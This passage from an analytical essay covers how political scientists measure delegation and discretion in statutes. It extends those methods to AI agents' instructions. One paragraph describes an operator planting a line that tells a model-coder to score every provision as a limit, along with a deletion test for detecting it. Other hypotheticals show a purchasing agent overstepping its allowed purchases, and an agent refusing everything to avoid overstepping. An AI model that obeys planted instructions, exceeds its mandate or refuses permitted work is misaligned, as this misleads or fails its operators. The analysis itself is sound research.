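Randazzo and colleagues may also have counted more than the statutes' own text. They took the text from a legal database and used a web browser to count the words. One section of the Texas penal code, on aggravated sexual assault, comes to 166,493 words, against 1,967 for the section on falsely claiming to be a lawyer. A legislature is unlikely to have written a single section longer than most novels. Randazzo and colleagues mention the section's many references to court decisions, so the count probably includes notes that the database's editors added. If so, a statute's word count grows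 each time a court interprets it, and partly measures how much guidance earlier judges have left.

Another of their results better supports the idea that lawmakers use detail for control. Statutes in states that elect their top judges were 44 percent longer than those in states that appoint them, and statutes in states where voters decide only whether to retain a judge were 29 percent longer. Legislators who have less say over who becomes a judge may write more to guide the judges they get. But the type of selection and the state's ideology together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in length.

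### Counting provisions instead of words

One fix is to count only the sentences that have legal force. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli use software that identifies each sentence's subject and verb and whether the sentence is negative. Rules then sort the sentences into four types. "The Governor shall act" is a delegation, "the Governor shall not act" is a constraint, "the Governor may act" is a permission, and "the Governor retains the power to act" is an entitlement. Titles, statements of purpose and other text without legal force are mostly left out of the count.

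They applied this to a century of American state laws and examined how the laws changed when states adopted merit systems, which made it harder for politicians to dismiss officials. The number of provisions rose by about 15 percent. A rival theory had predicted a fall, because expert officials should need less guidance.

But the count includes all four types, and all four became more common after the reforms. A sentence that permits an agency to act therefore adds as much to "legislative detail" as one that forbids it to act. The repair removes padding but doesn't separate new powers from new limits. A researcher could subtract the permissions, since the software labels them, but the labels need care. Under its rules, an order that a governor "shall" close an office on a fixed date is a delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran's coders would not have counted it as one, because it leaves the governor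 nothing to decide.

The software also finds delegations better than it finds constraints, which matter most for measuring control. When Vannoni and colleagues compared its counts with hand coding of more than 150 EU laws, the two sets of counts shared 44 percent of their variation for delegations but only 6 percent for constraints. They suspect that part of the problem lies in the hand coding, since deciding what constrains the Commission is partly subjective.

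Bolton and Thrower's repair is to measure the grant separately. Every year Congress decides how much new money each agency may commit, and its appropriations committees publish reports that tell the agency how to use it. The reports are not law, but agencies that ignore them risk a smaller budget or stricter terms the following year. For agency *i* in year *t*,

discretion*ᵢₜ* = new budget authority*ᵢₜ* / pages of the report about the agency*ᵢₜ*

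From 1980 to 2013, the typical score was about $134 million per page of instructions, in 2009 dollars. On average, an agency with 1 percent more money has 0.4 percent more pages. An agency with $1 billion and ten pages has a score of $100 million per page. If its budget doubles and its report grows at that rate, it will have about 13 pages and a score of about $152 million per page. Someone who counted only pages might conclude that Congress had tightened control, although the agency has twice as much money and only about a third more instructions.

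Because the same agencies appear every year, Bolton and Thrower can compare each agency with itself over time, which holds its subject roughly constant. In these comparisons, discretion is about 16 percent lower when the party opposed to the President controls the chamber that wrote the report. The theory predicts this difference, and neither a national drafting style nor an agency's permanent complexity would explain it.

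However, the measure uses money as a proxy for authority, and an agency's budget may not reflect how much authority it has. A regulator with a modest staff can change a whole industry, while an agency that posts pension cheques may handle billions and decide almost nothing. Bolton and Thrower leave out spending that doesn't go through the yearly process, such as Medicare and Medicaid, as well as agencies funded by fees. Dividing by pages also still assumes that more text means more control. That assumption is safer for committee reports than for statutes because the reports consist largely of instructions about spending.

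### Longer instructions for AI agents

Neither repair is easy to apply to AI agents. Vannoni and colleagues warn that their rules would not work well outside legal language, and operators rarely write "shall" in their instructions. A company could divide its purchasing agent's monthly budget by the number of words in the agent's instructions, but it couldn't do this for an agent that answers customers' emails, because that agent has no budget.

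The assumption behind the word count is also weaker for AI agents, because their instructions contain so many kinds of text. Suppose the company adds one line to its purchasing agent's configuration:

| What the line adds | Example | Effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The warehouse closes at 4 p.m. on Fridays | None, though it may prevent a failed delivery |
| A worked example | A past order for paper, with the reasons for choosing the supplier | Unclear, because the model may copy it or treat it as one possibility |
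| A tool | How to use the new price-comparison service | More, if the service comes with it |
| A permission | Orders from overseas suppliers are allowed | More |
| A repeated rule | The $500 cap again, in capital letters | None on paper, though compliance may improve |
| A new limit | No orders from suppliers that have missed a delivery | Less |

Only the last line clearly takes away a choice. Statutes also contain definitions and statements of purpose, but they seldom include a manual for the equipment the agency will use.

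The length of an AI agent's configuration is also a poorer sign of what the principal wants than the length of a statute is. In Huber and colleagues' theory, legislators need time and expertise to write detailed statutes, and they have to bargain with the other chamber and the governor to pass them. A legislature that goes through this presumably wanted the detail. An operator, by contrast, can paste in a staff handbook in seconds, or have a model write the instructions, and may never read the result. A long configuration may therefore reflect careful thought about limits or just a lack of editing.

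The most serious difference is that adding instructions can make a model follow the existing ones less reliably. An agency has lawyers to look things up, and a new section of a statute does not usually make officials forget an old one. A model has to apply every instruction at once while it does the task. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, and lengthened the list in steps up to 500 words. At 500, even the best models included only 68 percent of the words. The models also tended to favour instructions earlier in the list.

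These models are all more than a year old, and later ones probably do better. A requirement to include a keyword is also an odd rule, since it restricts what a report contains and not what an AI agent may do. But the experiment isolates the effect of the number of instructions, because every instruction is equally simple and none contradicts another.

Whether such a decline reduces control depends on which rules matter. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*(*n*), the expected number of rules it follows is

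*K*(*n*) = *n* · *p*(*n*)

With 500 instructions and 68 percent compliance, *K* is 340, whereas a model given 100 instructions can follow at most 100. By this count the longer list still controls more of the report. But an operator usually cares about a few rules much more than the rest. Suppose ten rules matter, and the model follows each of them 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will follow all ten in about 90 percent of runs. If the operator adds ninety rules about greetings and date formats, and compliance with each rule drops to 90 percent, the model will follow all ten important rules in only about 35 percent of runs.

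In that case, a longer text means looser control. The longer configuration contains every limit in the shorter one, so it would score as tighter on a word count, yet the AI agent breaks the important limits far more often. A cap enforced by the payment system would still hold, because the software rejects a large order however many other rules the model has to follow. Whether added length loosens control therefore depends on how much of the control rests on instructions, and on how many instructions the model can handle.

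### When more detail helps

There is also a good case that longer texts mean tighter control, because a short instruction leaves gaps that a model has to fill by guessing. "Don't spend too much" might mean $50 or $5,000. "Never spend more than $500 on an order, including tax and delivery, and never split a purchase to stay under the limit" is eighteen words longer and leaves much less to misread. Swedish statutes can be short because judges can turn to the preparatory reports. An AI agent with a short configuration often has nothing comparable beyond what it learned in training, so its operator may need to write more than a Swedish legislator would.

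The HiddenLayer tests by McCauley and colleagues provide some evidence that the content of added instructions matters more than their length. Adding clauses that told models to ignore attempts to override a rule made the instructions longer, and compliance rose. Dictating the exact refusal made them longer still, but measured compliance fell.

Huber and Shipan might reasonably say that this supports them, since they always meant length as a stand-in for specific instructions about a single subject. The trouble is that the stand-in has to be good enough, and for AI agents nobody seems to have checked. A company could do so by keeping the content fixed and changing only the length. For the purchasing agent, it could write the same 20 provisions in four ways:

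- plainly, in about 300 words
- with every provision restated several times, in about 1,500 words
- with 1,200 words of harmless background about the company
- with 1,200 words of worked examples

People who don't know the test's purpose would read each version and mark 50 purchasing tasks as "may do alone", "must ask" or "may not do". If their answers differed between versions, the versions would not have the same content, and the company would have to rewrite them. The worked examples would probably cause the most differences, because an example nearly always implies something that the rules leave open.

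The AI agent would then attempt the same tasks 1,000 times under each version, in the company's pretend purchasing system. Software would record how often it overstepped, and how often it asked permission or refused when it could have acted alone. Both counts are needed because an AI agent could avoid overstepping by refusing everything, without using the discretion its operator gave it. The company should shuffle the order of the provisions between runs, so that a limit doesn't have more effect just because it appears near the top. It should also prepare several wordings of each version, in case an unlucky phrase in one of them skews the results. If the AI agent oversteps in about 20 percent of runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 1.8 percentage points.

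A fifth version, also about 300 words long but with three of the five limits replaced by harmless facts, would make the results easier to interpret. Comparing it with the plain version would show how much the limits matter, and comparing the first four versions with each other would show how much length matters. If removing limits changed the AI agent's behaviour greatly and adding words hardly changed it, the company could ignore length and read the rules. If restating the rules reduced overstepping while background text increased it, two configurations of 1,500 words could have opposite effects, and correcting for length alone would not distinguish them.

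## Whether coders agree, and whether agreement is enough

Two people can read the same provision, such as the six-year rule in the base-closing law, and disagree about what it does. Word counts avoid this problem, since two word processors give nearly the same total. Researchers who code the rules themselves therefore ask two or more people to code the same texts separately, then compare the results. If the coders often disagree, a law's score depends partly on who read it, but even when they agree, the score may be wrong because they may all have made the same mistake.

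### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of cases that two coders mark the same way. It can flatter them when the thing they are looking for is rare. Direct oversight, for example, appears in only 7 percent of Epstein and O'Halloran's laws. Suppose two coders check 100 laws for it, and each finds it in seven:

| | Second coder finds it | Second coder does not |
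|---|---|---|
| First coder finds it | 3 | 4 |
| First coder does not | 4 | 89 |

They agree on 92 laws out of 100, which sounds good. But 89 of those are laws in which neither found anything. Two coders who each marked 7 percent of the laws at random, without reading any of them, would be expected to agree 87 percent of the time:

*p*ₑ = (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93) = 0.8698

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

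*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.8698)/(1 − 0.8698) = 0.39

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.39 is poor. It is low because, as the table shows, at least one coder found direct oversight in 11 laws, but both found it in only three. If the coders had agreed on 92 percent of laws when coding for time limits, which half the laws contain, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.84.

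Kappa shows whether coders can recognise a type of constraint, but not how far the scores are off. Eight disagreements in 100 laws affect the constraint ratio equally whether the type is rare or common, while kappa varies with how common the type is. A reader therefore also needs the raw count of disagreements.

### What one wrong code does

Miscoding one constraint changes *f* by 1/14 on the American checklist and by 1/12 on the European one. In an American law with the average delegation ratio, this error changes *d* by 0.02, about a ninth of the mean score.

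Miscoding delegation distorts the scores more in a short law. Mistaking a fixed order for a grant of authority raises *r* by 0.022 in a law of average length (45 provisions) and by 0.20 in a law with five provisions. If *f* is average, the same mistake raises *d* by about 0.015 in the longer law and about 0.14 in the shorter one.

If two coders agreed on 92 percent of laws for every type of constraint, they would differ on an average of 1.1 of the 14 types per law (14 × 0.08). That is a serious problem for measuring how much discretion one act leaves, but it matters much less for comparing groups of laws, as long as the errors are random. If coding errors scatter the scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, and half of the 257 laws date from periods of divided government, the errors add only about 0.0025 to the standard error of the difference between the two halves. Epstein and O'Halloran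 found a difference of about 0.04.

Mistakes in the same direction do not average out. If a coder regularly overlooks grants of authority in tax laws, Congress will appear to keep more control over tax than it does, however many tax laws the sample contains.

### What the main datasets report

Epstein and O'Halloran's appendix describes several rounds of checking but gives no figure for how often the two original coders agreed. The checking probably removed many careless mistakes. But once a team has settled its disagreements, the final scores don't show which items the coders found hard, or whether a different team would have settled those disagreements the same way.

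Evidence on coder agreement is also thin for the European data. In 2023, Franchino and colleagues compared Franchino's and Migliorati's collections and discussed the effects of coding mistakes, but gave no agreement figure for either. One may be easy to get, because Franchino's laws run to 1993 and Migliorati's start in 1985, so any law in both collections has had two coders. The 2023 comparison dropped duplicates because it addressed a different question.

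A newer dataset, from Benn's *Unilateral Action Reconsidered* (2024), has a much fuller record. It covers 1,641 executive orders, memoranda and proclamations that American presidents issued between 1936 and 2021. Benn gave each directive two scores from 1 to 4 instead of counting its provisions. One score measures how far the directive authorises an agency to act (delegation), and the other measures how much choice it leaves about what to do (discretion). An order that set up a commission to recommend an Arctic research policy scores low on delegation, because the commission could only advise, but high on discretion, because it could recommend almost anything. A memorandum that told agencies to issue specific rules protecting people in classified research scores high on delegation and low on discretion.

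Benn trained four undergraduate assistants, met them every week to discuss difficult documents, and revised the codebook where they disagreed. All five then scored 185 documents independently:

| Measure | Delegation | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| All five gave exactly the same score | 53% | 47% |
| Average pair came within one point | 89% | 95% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa, but it handles more than two coders and can treat a gap of one point as less serious than a gap of three. Benn cites a rule of thumb that 0.80 satisfies everyone and 0.60 is acceptable in most situations, so these are good results for a task that needs this much judgement. The figures for coming within one point are less impressive than they look, because two people who scored at random on a four-point scale would come within one point of each other 62.5 percent of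 the time.

Benn's coders also had some help from the rules. They did not score documents whose meaning depended on another text, such as an order to carry out a plan it didn't include, and they were to score only what the directive itself requested. For example, a 1936 order abolishing the customs port at Fort Pierce, Florida, gets the lowest score on both scales, although officials presumably had work to do afterwards. The second rule makes agreement easier because coders don't have to guess at consequences, but it leaves out any authority that officials draw from elsewhere.

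High agreement on Benn's scales also doesn't show whether they measure the same thing as Epstein and O'Halloran's index. A 2010 order on recruiting federal employees with disabilities has the top score for discretion because Benn's coders considered its timelines and reporting requirements procedural and ignored them. On Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen-item checklist, the reporting requirements would have lowered the score. Two teams, each using a different one of these methods, could both reach an alpha of 0.80 and still rank the same documents differently.

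### When everyone reads the same faulty text

Agreement statistics cannot reveal an error in the text that both coders read. If a *Congressional Quarterly* summary omits a grant of authority, both coders will miss it and agree on that item.

Bolton and Thrower checked two laws with extreme scores against the text of the statutes. The first was the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968, which has a score of zero on the index, meaning that it delegates nothing. The act capped the number of federal civilian employees at its level on June 30, 1966. It let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies between agencies whenever he thought it necessary or appropriate. He could also make whatever regulations he thought the cap required. The act also let the Treasury Secretary exempt corporations from some of its tax requirements. These are grants of authority by any reasonable reading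 of Epstein and O'Halloran's rules, so the score of zero looks like a plain error.

The second law, the 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American aid program, is a weaker example. The statute's limits on interest rates match nothing on the checklist, so they could not have lowered the law's score of 1.00. Bolton and Thrower also found a duty to report to Congress twice a year, which is on the checklist, but it appears in a Senate committee's report, not in the statute. A coder who had read every word of the act might still have given it 1.00. The problem here is the checklist and the assumption that Congress gives instructions only in statutes.

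Two laws picked for their extreme scores cannot show how common such errors are. The 1968 case is worrying mainly because it concerns tax. Epstein and O'Halloran's account of why Congress delegates relies on the contrast between tax, where Congress keeps control, and areas such as health and the environment, where it doesn't. If journalists who summarised tax laws covered rates and deductions but skipped officials' powers, some of that contrast would come from the summaries. Similarly, if later summaries described procedures more fully than earlier ones, constraints would appear to increase over the decades even if Congress had not changed how it wrote laws.

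Someone could test both possibilities by drawing 40 laws at random from different subjects and decades, coding each one from its summary and again from the full statute, and comparing the scores. The obstacle has always been the amount of reading. Software can process whole statutes, so political scientists have been trying to get it to apply the coding rules.

### Teaching software to code statutes

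Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on the EU laws that Franchino had coded by hand. They then applied them to EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. They used a separate classifier for each thing they wanted to find, and each one combined many small decision trees based on whether particular words or pairs of words appear in a provision.

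The *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* describe training data of 8,417 provisions drawn from Franchino's 158 laws. Of these, 1,296 delegated authority to member states and 528 to the Commission, but many constraints were extremely rare. For example, only one provision required member states to hold public hearings.

Rarity creates the same trap for software as for human coders. One of the rival methods that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli tried was 99.5 percent accurate at detecting reporting requirements on the Commission, although it didn't find a single one. Researchers therefore use two other figures. Precision is the share of the program's finds that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

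*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The classifier for public hearings before the Commission found every provision the human coder had marked, and about 70% of the provisions it flagged were correct, so its F1 score was about 0.82. The delegation classifiers scored 0.75 for the Commission and 0.73 for member states, somewhat better than the rival methods.

How a law's text is divided can change its delegation ratio, the share of provisions that delegate authority. According to a footnote in the supplementary materials, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli used the same laws and coding scheme as Franchino but got lower ratios because they divided the laws more finely.

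For their main test of validity, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained the software on a random 10 percent of the hand-coded provisions and reproduced an important finding from the original study. This is useful evidence that software can extend a small amount of hand coding to many more provisions. But a finding about averages can hold despite a lot of random error, as the divided-government example showed. The software also learned from the original codes, so it would reproduce any systematic errors in them.

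They also checked whether the classifiers behaved differently on laws passed after 1993, where the training data stopped. A classifier failed if its estimated probabilities jumped by more than 1 at that date. Since probabilities run from 0 to 1, it is hard to see how any classifier could have failed. The threshold may be a misprint, but the test as reported is little evidence that the classifiers behaved the same on later laws.

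In 2023, Franchino and colleagues assessed 16 constraint classifiers individually and found that five did well, three were middling and eight did poorly. They give four reasons for the weak results. Some categories use nearly the same words, such as "executive action required" and "executive action possible". Others, especially rulemaking requirements, use different words in every policy area. Several had too few examples to learn from. Finally, EU law has two sets of executives, and a program that registers only which words are present can confuse their duties. For example, one clause of a 1962 regulation constrains the Commission by having it decide after consulting a national authority, while another uses much the same words to constrain member states, which act after consulting the Commission.

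Their own alternative works from grammar, as the software of Vannoni and colleagues does. One of its rules, for instance, counts "the Commission shall inform" as a constraint. They compared this program and Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's with Migliorati's hand coding by correlating the number of constraints that each found in a law:

| Correlation with hand coding | Limits on national authorities | Limits on the Commission |
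|---|---|---|
| Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's word-based program | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Franchino and colleagues' grammar-based program | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The grammar-based program does better, but a correlation of 0.64 means that the two counts share only about 41 percent of their variation. The program also finds too many constraints. When a sentence said that member states "shall" do something, the human coder counted it as a constraint only if detailed rules followed, and no general rule of grammar could capture that distinction.

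The older program's counts agreed more closely with the newer program's than with the human coder's. Franchino and colleagues suggest that a program trained on old laws may struggle with newer ones. Another possibility is that the two programs make some of the same mistakes, even though they work quite differently. Either way, checking the programs against each other would have been a poor substitute for checking them against a person.

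The grammar-based approach has since grown into a full system. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, ran it on more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws. They say it performs very well against human annotation and beats transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The transformers they released with the study were fine-tuned for the task, so the result may not extend to the largest current models. Whichever method scores higher, a researcher who finds a mistake in a system of written rules can see which rule caused it and change that rule.

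Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) are more optimistic about language models. In *Delegation Across Democracies*, they fine-tuned several, including LegalBERT, a small model that runs on modest equipment, on legal text. They report that such models identify delegating provisions in landmark American laws with high accuracy. This doesn't contradict the European result, because the laws, the models and the task all differ. Delegation is also the easier half of the index to code. With Vannoni and colleagues' software, too, counts of delegations matched hand coding much better than counts of constraints did.

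### Coding an AI agent's configuration

EU drafters have repeated phrases such as "the Commission shall inform" for decades, and the grammar rules depend on that repetition. An AI agent's operator might instead write "use your judgement on substitutes, but keep the departments happy". One coder could read the second half as a duty to consult, and another as a remark about tone.

In a short configuration, such differences add up quickly. Recall the invented purchasing agent, with 8 grants among 20 provisions and 5 types of limit. Suppose one coder treats one of the eight grants as a fixed instruction. A second coder accepts all eight but doesn't count the vague line about departments as a consultation requirement. They agree on 18 of the 20 provisions, or 90 percent. Their scores are

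*d* = 7/20 × (1 − 5/14) = 0.225

*d* = 8/20 × (1 − 4/14) = 0.286

so the second score is 27 percent higher than the first. A study of many configurations could absorb that. A company deciding whether this particular AI agent has too much freedom could not.

Enforced limits are easier for coders to agree on. If the payment system rejects orders above $500, the limit is a number in a settings file that a program can read without judgement. Coders would still have to decide which type of constraint it is, but they would not argue about whether it exists. Reliability should therefore be highest for configurations that put most of their limits in software.

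Operators also revise configurations often, sometimes several times a week. Two coders who read the same configuration a few days apart may disagree because the text changed, so they need to record which version they used. If coders receive the standing instructions without the tool permissions, they will all miss the same grants, just as Epstein and O'Halloran's coders missed the powers in the 1968 act.

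### Language models as coders

A language model could recode a company's configuration in seconds after every edit, which no company would pay people to do. It could also code the same text many times, and a researcher could take the most common answer. How much the repetition helps depends on the kind of mistake the model makes.

Suppose a model classifies each provision as granting authority or not, and is right four times out of five. If its mistakes are random, two passes over the text agree on only 68 percent of provisions, but the majority answer from eleven passes is right almost 99 percent of the time. If it instead misclassifies the same fifth of the provisions in the same way on every pass, any two passes agree completely, but the majority answer from eleven is still right only 80 percent of the time. The final codes are worse in the second case despite the perfect agreement, so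 a high consistency score is weak evidence of accuracy when the "coders" are copies of one model.

Using different models helps because they don't all read a rule the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He and colleagues had a panel of models apply the same principles to 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The models sometimes reached different verdicts. Rewriting the ambiguous principles made the verdicts more consistent, and so did telling the models how to interpret them, much as legal canons guide judges.

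Rewriting "be sensible about cost" as "never spend more than $500" would make coders agree, but it would also remove discretion that the operator had granted, so the coders would be scoring a different configuration. Telling coders how to interpret vague lines leaves the configuration unchanged, but they may all adopt a reading that the AI agent, which was not given those interpretive rules, does not share.

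Language models have another weakness as coders that no human reader of a statute has. A configuration is written as instructions to a language model, so a model coding it may follow those instructions. A line such as "discuss only purchasing" might lead it to refuse the coding task. An operator who wanted a low score could add a sentence telling any reader to treat every provision as a limit. A researcher could check for this by deleting one suspicious line at a time and seeing whether the codes for the other lines change. Those codes should stay the same unless the deleted line altered what the other lines mean.

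### When the coder and the AI agent share a mistake

The most awkward case is when the coder and the AI agent are the same model or closely related models. Suppose a company writes that its purchasing agent may "reorder office supplies as needed", meaning paper and pens, but the model takes office supplies to include printers. As the coder, it records that the agent may buy printers on its own, and as the agent, it buys one. The score matches the agent's behavior but misstates what the company meant to allow.

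Whether this counts as an error depends on which meaning of discretion the score is meant to measure. A coder that shares the AI agent's misreadings can better predict the agent's conduct, and a more careful human coder might predict it worse. But if the score is meant to measure what the principal intended, the coder will miss those misreadings, which are the mistakes the company would want to find. Statutes rarely raise this problem because the political scientists who code them are not the officials who carry them out.

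A company can look for shared mistakes with a fairly small test. Whoever wrote the configuration marks 50 purchasing tasks as "may do alone", "must ask" or "may not do". Two models then mark the same tasks using only the configuration's text. Suppose each model differs from the author on eight tasks. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only one or two tasks and would agree with each other on at most 38 of the 50. If instead they have six of their eight mistakes in common, with the same wrong answers, they agree with each other on 46 tasks (92 percent), while each agrees with the author on only 42 (84 percent).

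The author's answers reveal the six tasks on which both models misread the text, although the 92 percent figure alone would suggest that the coding was reliable. The author should rewrite the lines covering those tasks before the AI agent places another order. The author can also be wrong, and may have forgotten what they wrote or may realize, on seeing a particular task, that they never decided whether the agent may do it. If they never decided, the configuration has no settled meaning for the coders to recover, and the author has to make that decision.

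## Whether statutory text predicts what agencies do

Even if coders scored every provision of a statute correctly, the agency might still behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from the text. Scholars call the discretion that the text grants formal discretion, and the discretion that the agency has or uses in practice actual discretion. They have mostly tested the indices by checking whether legislatures write laws as theories of delegation predict. Far fewer scholars have compared the scores with what agencies did afterwards.

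### Validation by legislative choice

Many of these tests start from what Lowande and Shipan call the "ally principle", that legislators grant more discretion to an executive that shares their aims. Epstein and O'Halloran's scores fit this principle, since they were lower under divided government. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* finds the same pattern in the American states, where laws contain more sentences that give the governor powers when one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, even after subtracting those that restrict the governor. In the EU, Migliorati found that the Commission gets more discretion relative to national administrations when member states can pass a law by qualified majority instead of unanimously, and when member states disagree more in the Council.

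If the scores were mostly noise, researchers with different texts and coding methods would be unlikely to keep finding patterns that the theory predicts, so the results support the indices as records of what legislators chose to write. But none of these tests measures what agencies do after a law passes. Similarly, a list of a family's curfews could confirm that parents set a later curfew for the child they trust more, even if both children came home at midnight.

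Defenders of the indices can argue that experienced legislators would not keep bargaining over limits that never worked. This argument has some merit, because detailed limits take time and lose votes. But legislators also write limits to satisfy an interest group or to show voters that they acted, and a limit can do either without changing what an agency does.

### Using the index to investigate practice

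Gastinger and Heldt use the same index for formal and actual discretion. They argue that software can now compute the European Commission's formal discretion accurately enough across the EU's secondary legislation, and that scholars should therefore give priority to studying the Commission's actual discretion. Their claim about software is too optimistic, since a year later Franchino and colleagues rated half of the available constraint classifiers as poor, but the case for studying practice doesn't depend on it.

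Their technique uses the index to guide an investigation that produces an exact value for the Commission's actual discretion. They demonstrate it on the Development Cooperation Instrument, the regulation behind an EU development fund. Because the categories stay the same, other scholars can repeat the exercise on other laws and compare the results.

An invented regulation shows what such a comparison could reveal. It has 50 provisions, of which 20 grant authority to the Commission, and it contains 6 of the 12 types of constraint on the European checklist:

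formal *d* = 20/50 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.20

The investigator then interviews officials. The Commission never had the staff to use five of its powers, and three types of constraint never limited anyone, because one committee approved everything and nobody read the reports, for instance. Removing these items gives

actual *d* = 15/50 × (1 − 3/12) = 0.225

The statutory text was misleading on 8 of the 26 items, but the errors nearly cancelled out, so the two total scores are close. A scholar who compared only the totals would conclude that the text was a good guide to practice. The list of items on which the text correctly predicted practice is more informative than either total.

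An investigator who follows the index's categories may also miss anything the text does not mention, such as a private understanding between the Commission and a member state. The work is slow, and an in-depth study of one regulation can show how formal and actual discretion differ, but not how often they differ.

### Experts' scores and presidents' orders

Lowande and Shipan provide broader evidence that discretion goes with action, although their scores come from experts and not from statutes. Their 128 scholars each saw 20 random pairs of policy areas and chose the one in which the president had more discretion. With 54 areas, each appeared in about 95 comparisons. Writing *s* for an area's score and *q* for how well an expert's answers match those of the others, the model for the chance that the expert picks area *j* over area *i* is

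*P* = exp[*q*(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)] / (1 + exp[*q*(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)])

If trade scores one point above gun control, an expert with *q* = 1 picks trade 73 percent of the time, and an expert with *q* = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. The model's scores are the ones that best fit all the experts' choices. Immigration, trade, intelligence and defence scored high, while abortion, gun control and monetary policy scored low.

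Areas that scored one standard deviation higher typically had about two more significant executive orders between 1992 and 2018. The relationship was stronger when Lowande and Shipan left out insignificant orders and added other kinds of directive. On some measures, war, intelligence and trade account for much of the relationship.

The experts' answers may be circular, because experts who remember that presidents have issued many proclamations on tariffs will tend to say that presidents have wide discretion over tariffs. Lowande and Shipan checked whether political scientists were just repeating their field's theories, and found that the other experts, mostly legal scholars, gave similar answers. But legal scholars also learn about presidents' orders from the news. The survey named the four most recent presidents, and the relationship weakens for orders before 1992. Lowande and Shipan take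 this as a sign that the experts answered for the right period, but we would also expect it if the experts inferred discretion from orders they remembered.

The experts' scores had no relationship with two existing measures of agency discretion, one based on statutes and one on appropriations. A president's discretion differs from an agency's, so this result doesn't count as a failed test of the statutory index. But it does mean that the survey's link to executive orders isn't evidence for that index.

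### Formal and actual independence

Scholars of courts and regulators have compared rules with practice far more often, but they study independence rather than discretion. An agency can be free from political interference and still have only a few narrow powers, so these studies test the discretion index only by analogy. They are relevant because they also use a score computed from legal provisions, and compare it with conduct.

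*An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton 2012) examines 13 measures that researchers use to compare judicial independence across countries. Three score formal rules, such as how long judges serve and who can remove them. The other ten are meant to capture practice, using sources such as surveys of experts or business executives and the US State Department's human rights reports. The averages below are simple means of the published correlations.

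| Measures compared | Pairs | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with rules | 3 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Practice with practice | 42 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Rules with practice | 30 | −0.13 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.21 means that the rules account for less than 5 percent of the variation in practice. One of the measures of practice correlates at only 0.26 to 0.32 with the three measures of rules, even though it reserves its top category for countries whose rules meet certain standards, including terms of at least seven years for senior judges.

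Part of the problem is that the measures of rules barely agree with each other. A poor measure of the rules can't correlate strongly with anything, however much the rules matter. A standard correction divides the correlation between two things by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the average agreement within each group stands in for reliability, this gives

0.21 / √(0.24 × 0.48) ≈ 0.62

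On this estimate, rules and practice are fairly strongly correlated, but poor measurement hides the correlation. The correction assumes that all three measures of rules are noisy measures of one underlying quantity, yet Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found no sign of a standard set of rules that protects judges. One measure covers mainly tenure and whether judicial decisions count as law, while another includes bans on military trials for civilians. The 0.62 may therefore be far too high. The correction still shows that a weak correlation can come from weak rules or from weak measurement, and the same applies to a discretion index whose coders disagree.

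For regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared formal and actual independence from politicians at 16 European agencies in finance, telecoms and competition. The formal score covers such things as terms of office, dismissal, the source of the agency's budget and who can overturn its decisions. The practical score covers such things as partisan appointments, how often people move between the agency and politics, and how much politicians influence its budget and regulation. Both run from 0 to 1, and the line that best fits the data is

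actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The standard error of the slope is 0.43, and formal independence explains 5 percent of the variation. Germany's finance regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than one would expect from their statutes. Sweden's finance regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less independent.

This estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.55 to 1.29, so the data are compatible both with formal rules having no effect on practice and with their translating fully into practice. With 16 agencies, only a correlation above about 0.5 would be statistically significant. Most of the formal scores also fall between 0.4 and 0.7, while those in the wider set of regulators that Gilardi had scored range from 0 to 0.83. The narrower spread among these 16 agencies makes any relationship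 harder to detect.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, had already concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Formal independence could still make independence in practice much more likely, just as smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for it.

The most favourable evidence for formal rules comes from *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), which studied regulators in seven sectors across 17 Western European countries. It inferred each agency's actual independence from two measures of how its chief executives came and went. Turnover is 1 divided by their average time in office in years, so an average of five years gives a turnover of 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed by a new chief executive within six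 months, so one in five gives a vulnerability of 20 percent.

Hanretty and Koop conclude that formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence, and that the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors who can block a change of policy) also matter. Their result is less direct than it looks, because formal indices give credit for long terms and protection from dismissal. Low turnover, which is treated as a sign of actual independence, therefore partly reflects politicians' obedience to those rules. That is still useful to know, since politicians might have ignored them. But a chief executive may also keep the job for years by doing whatever the minister wants.

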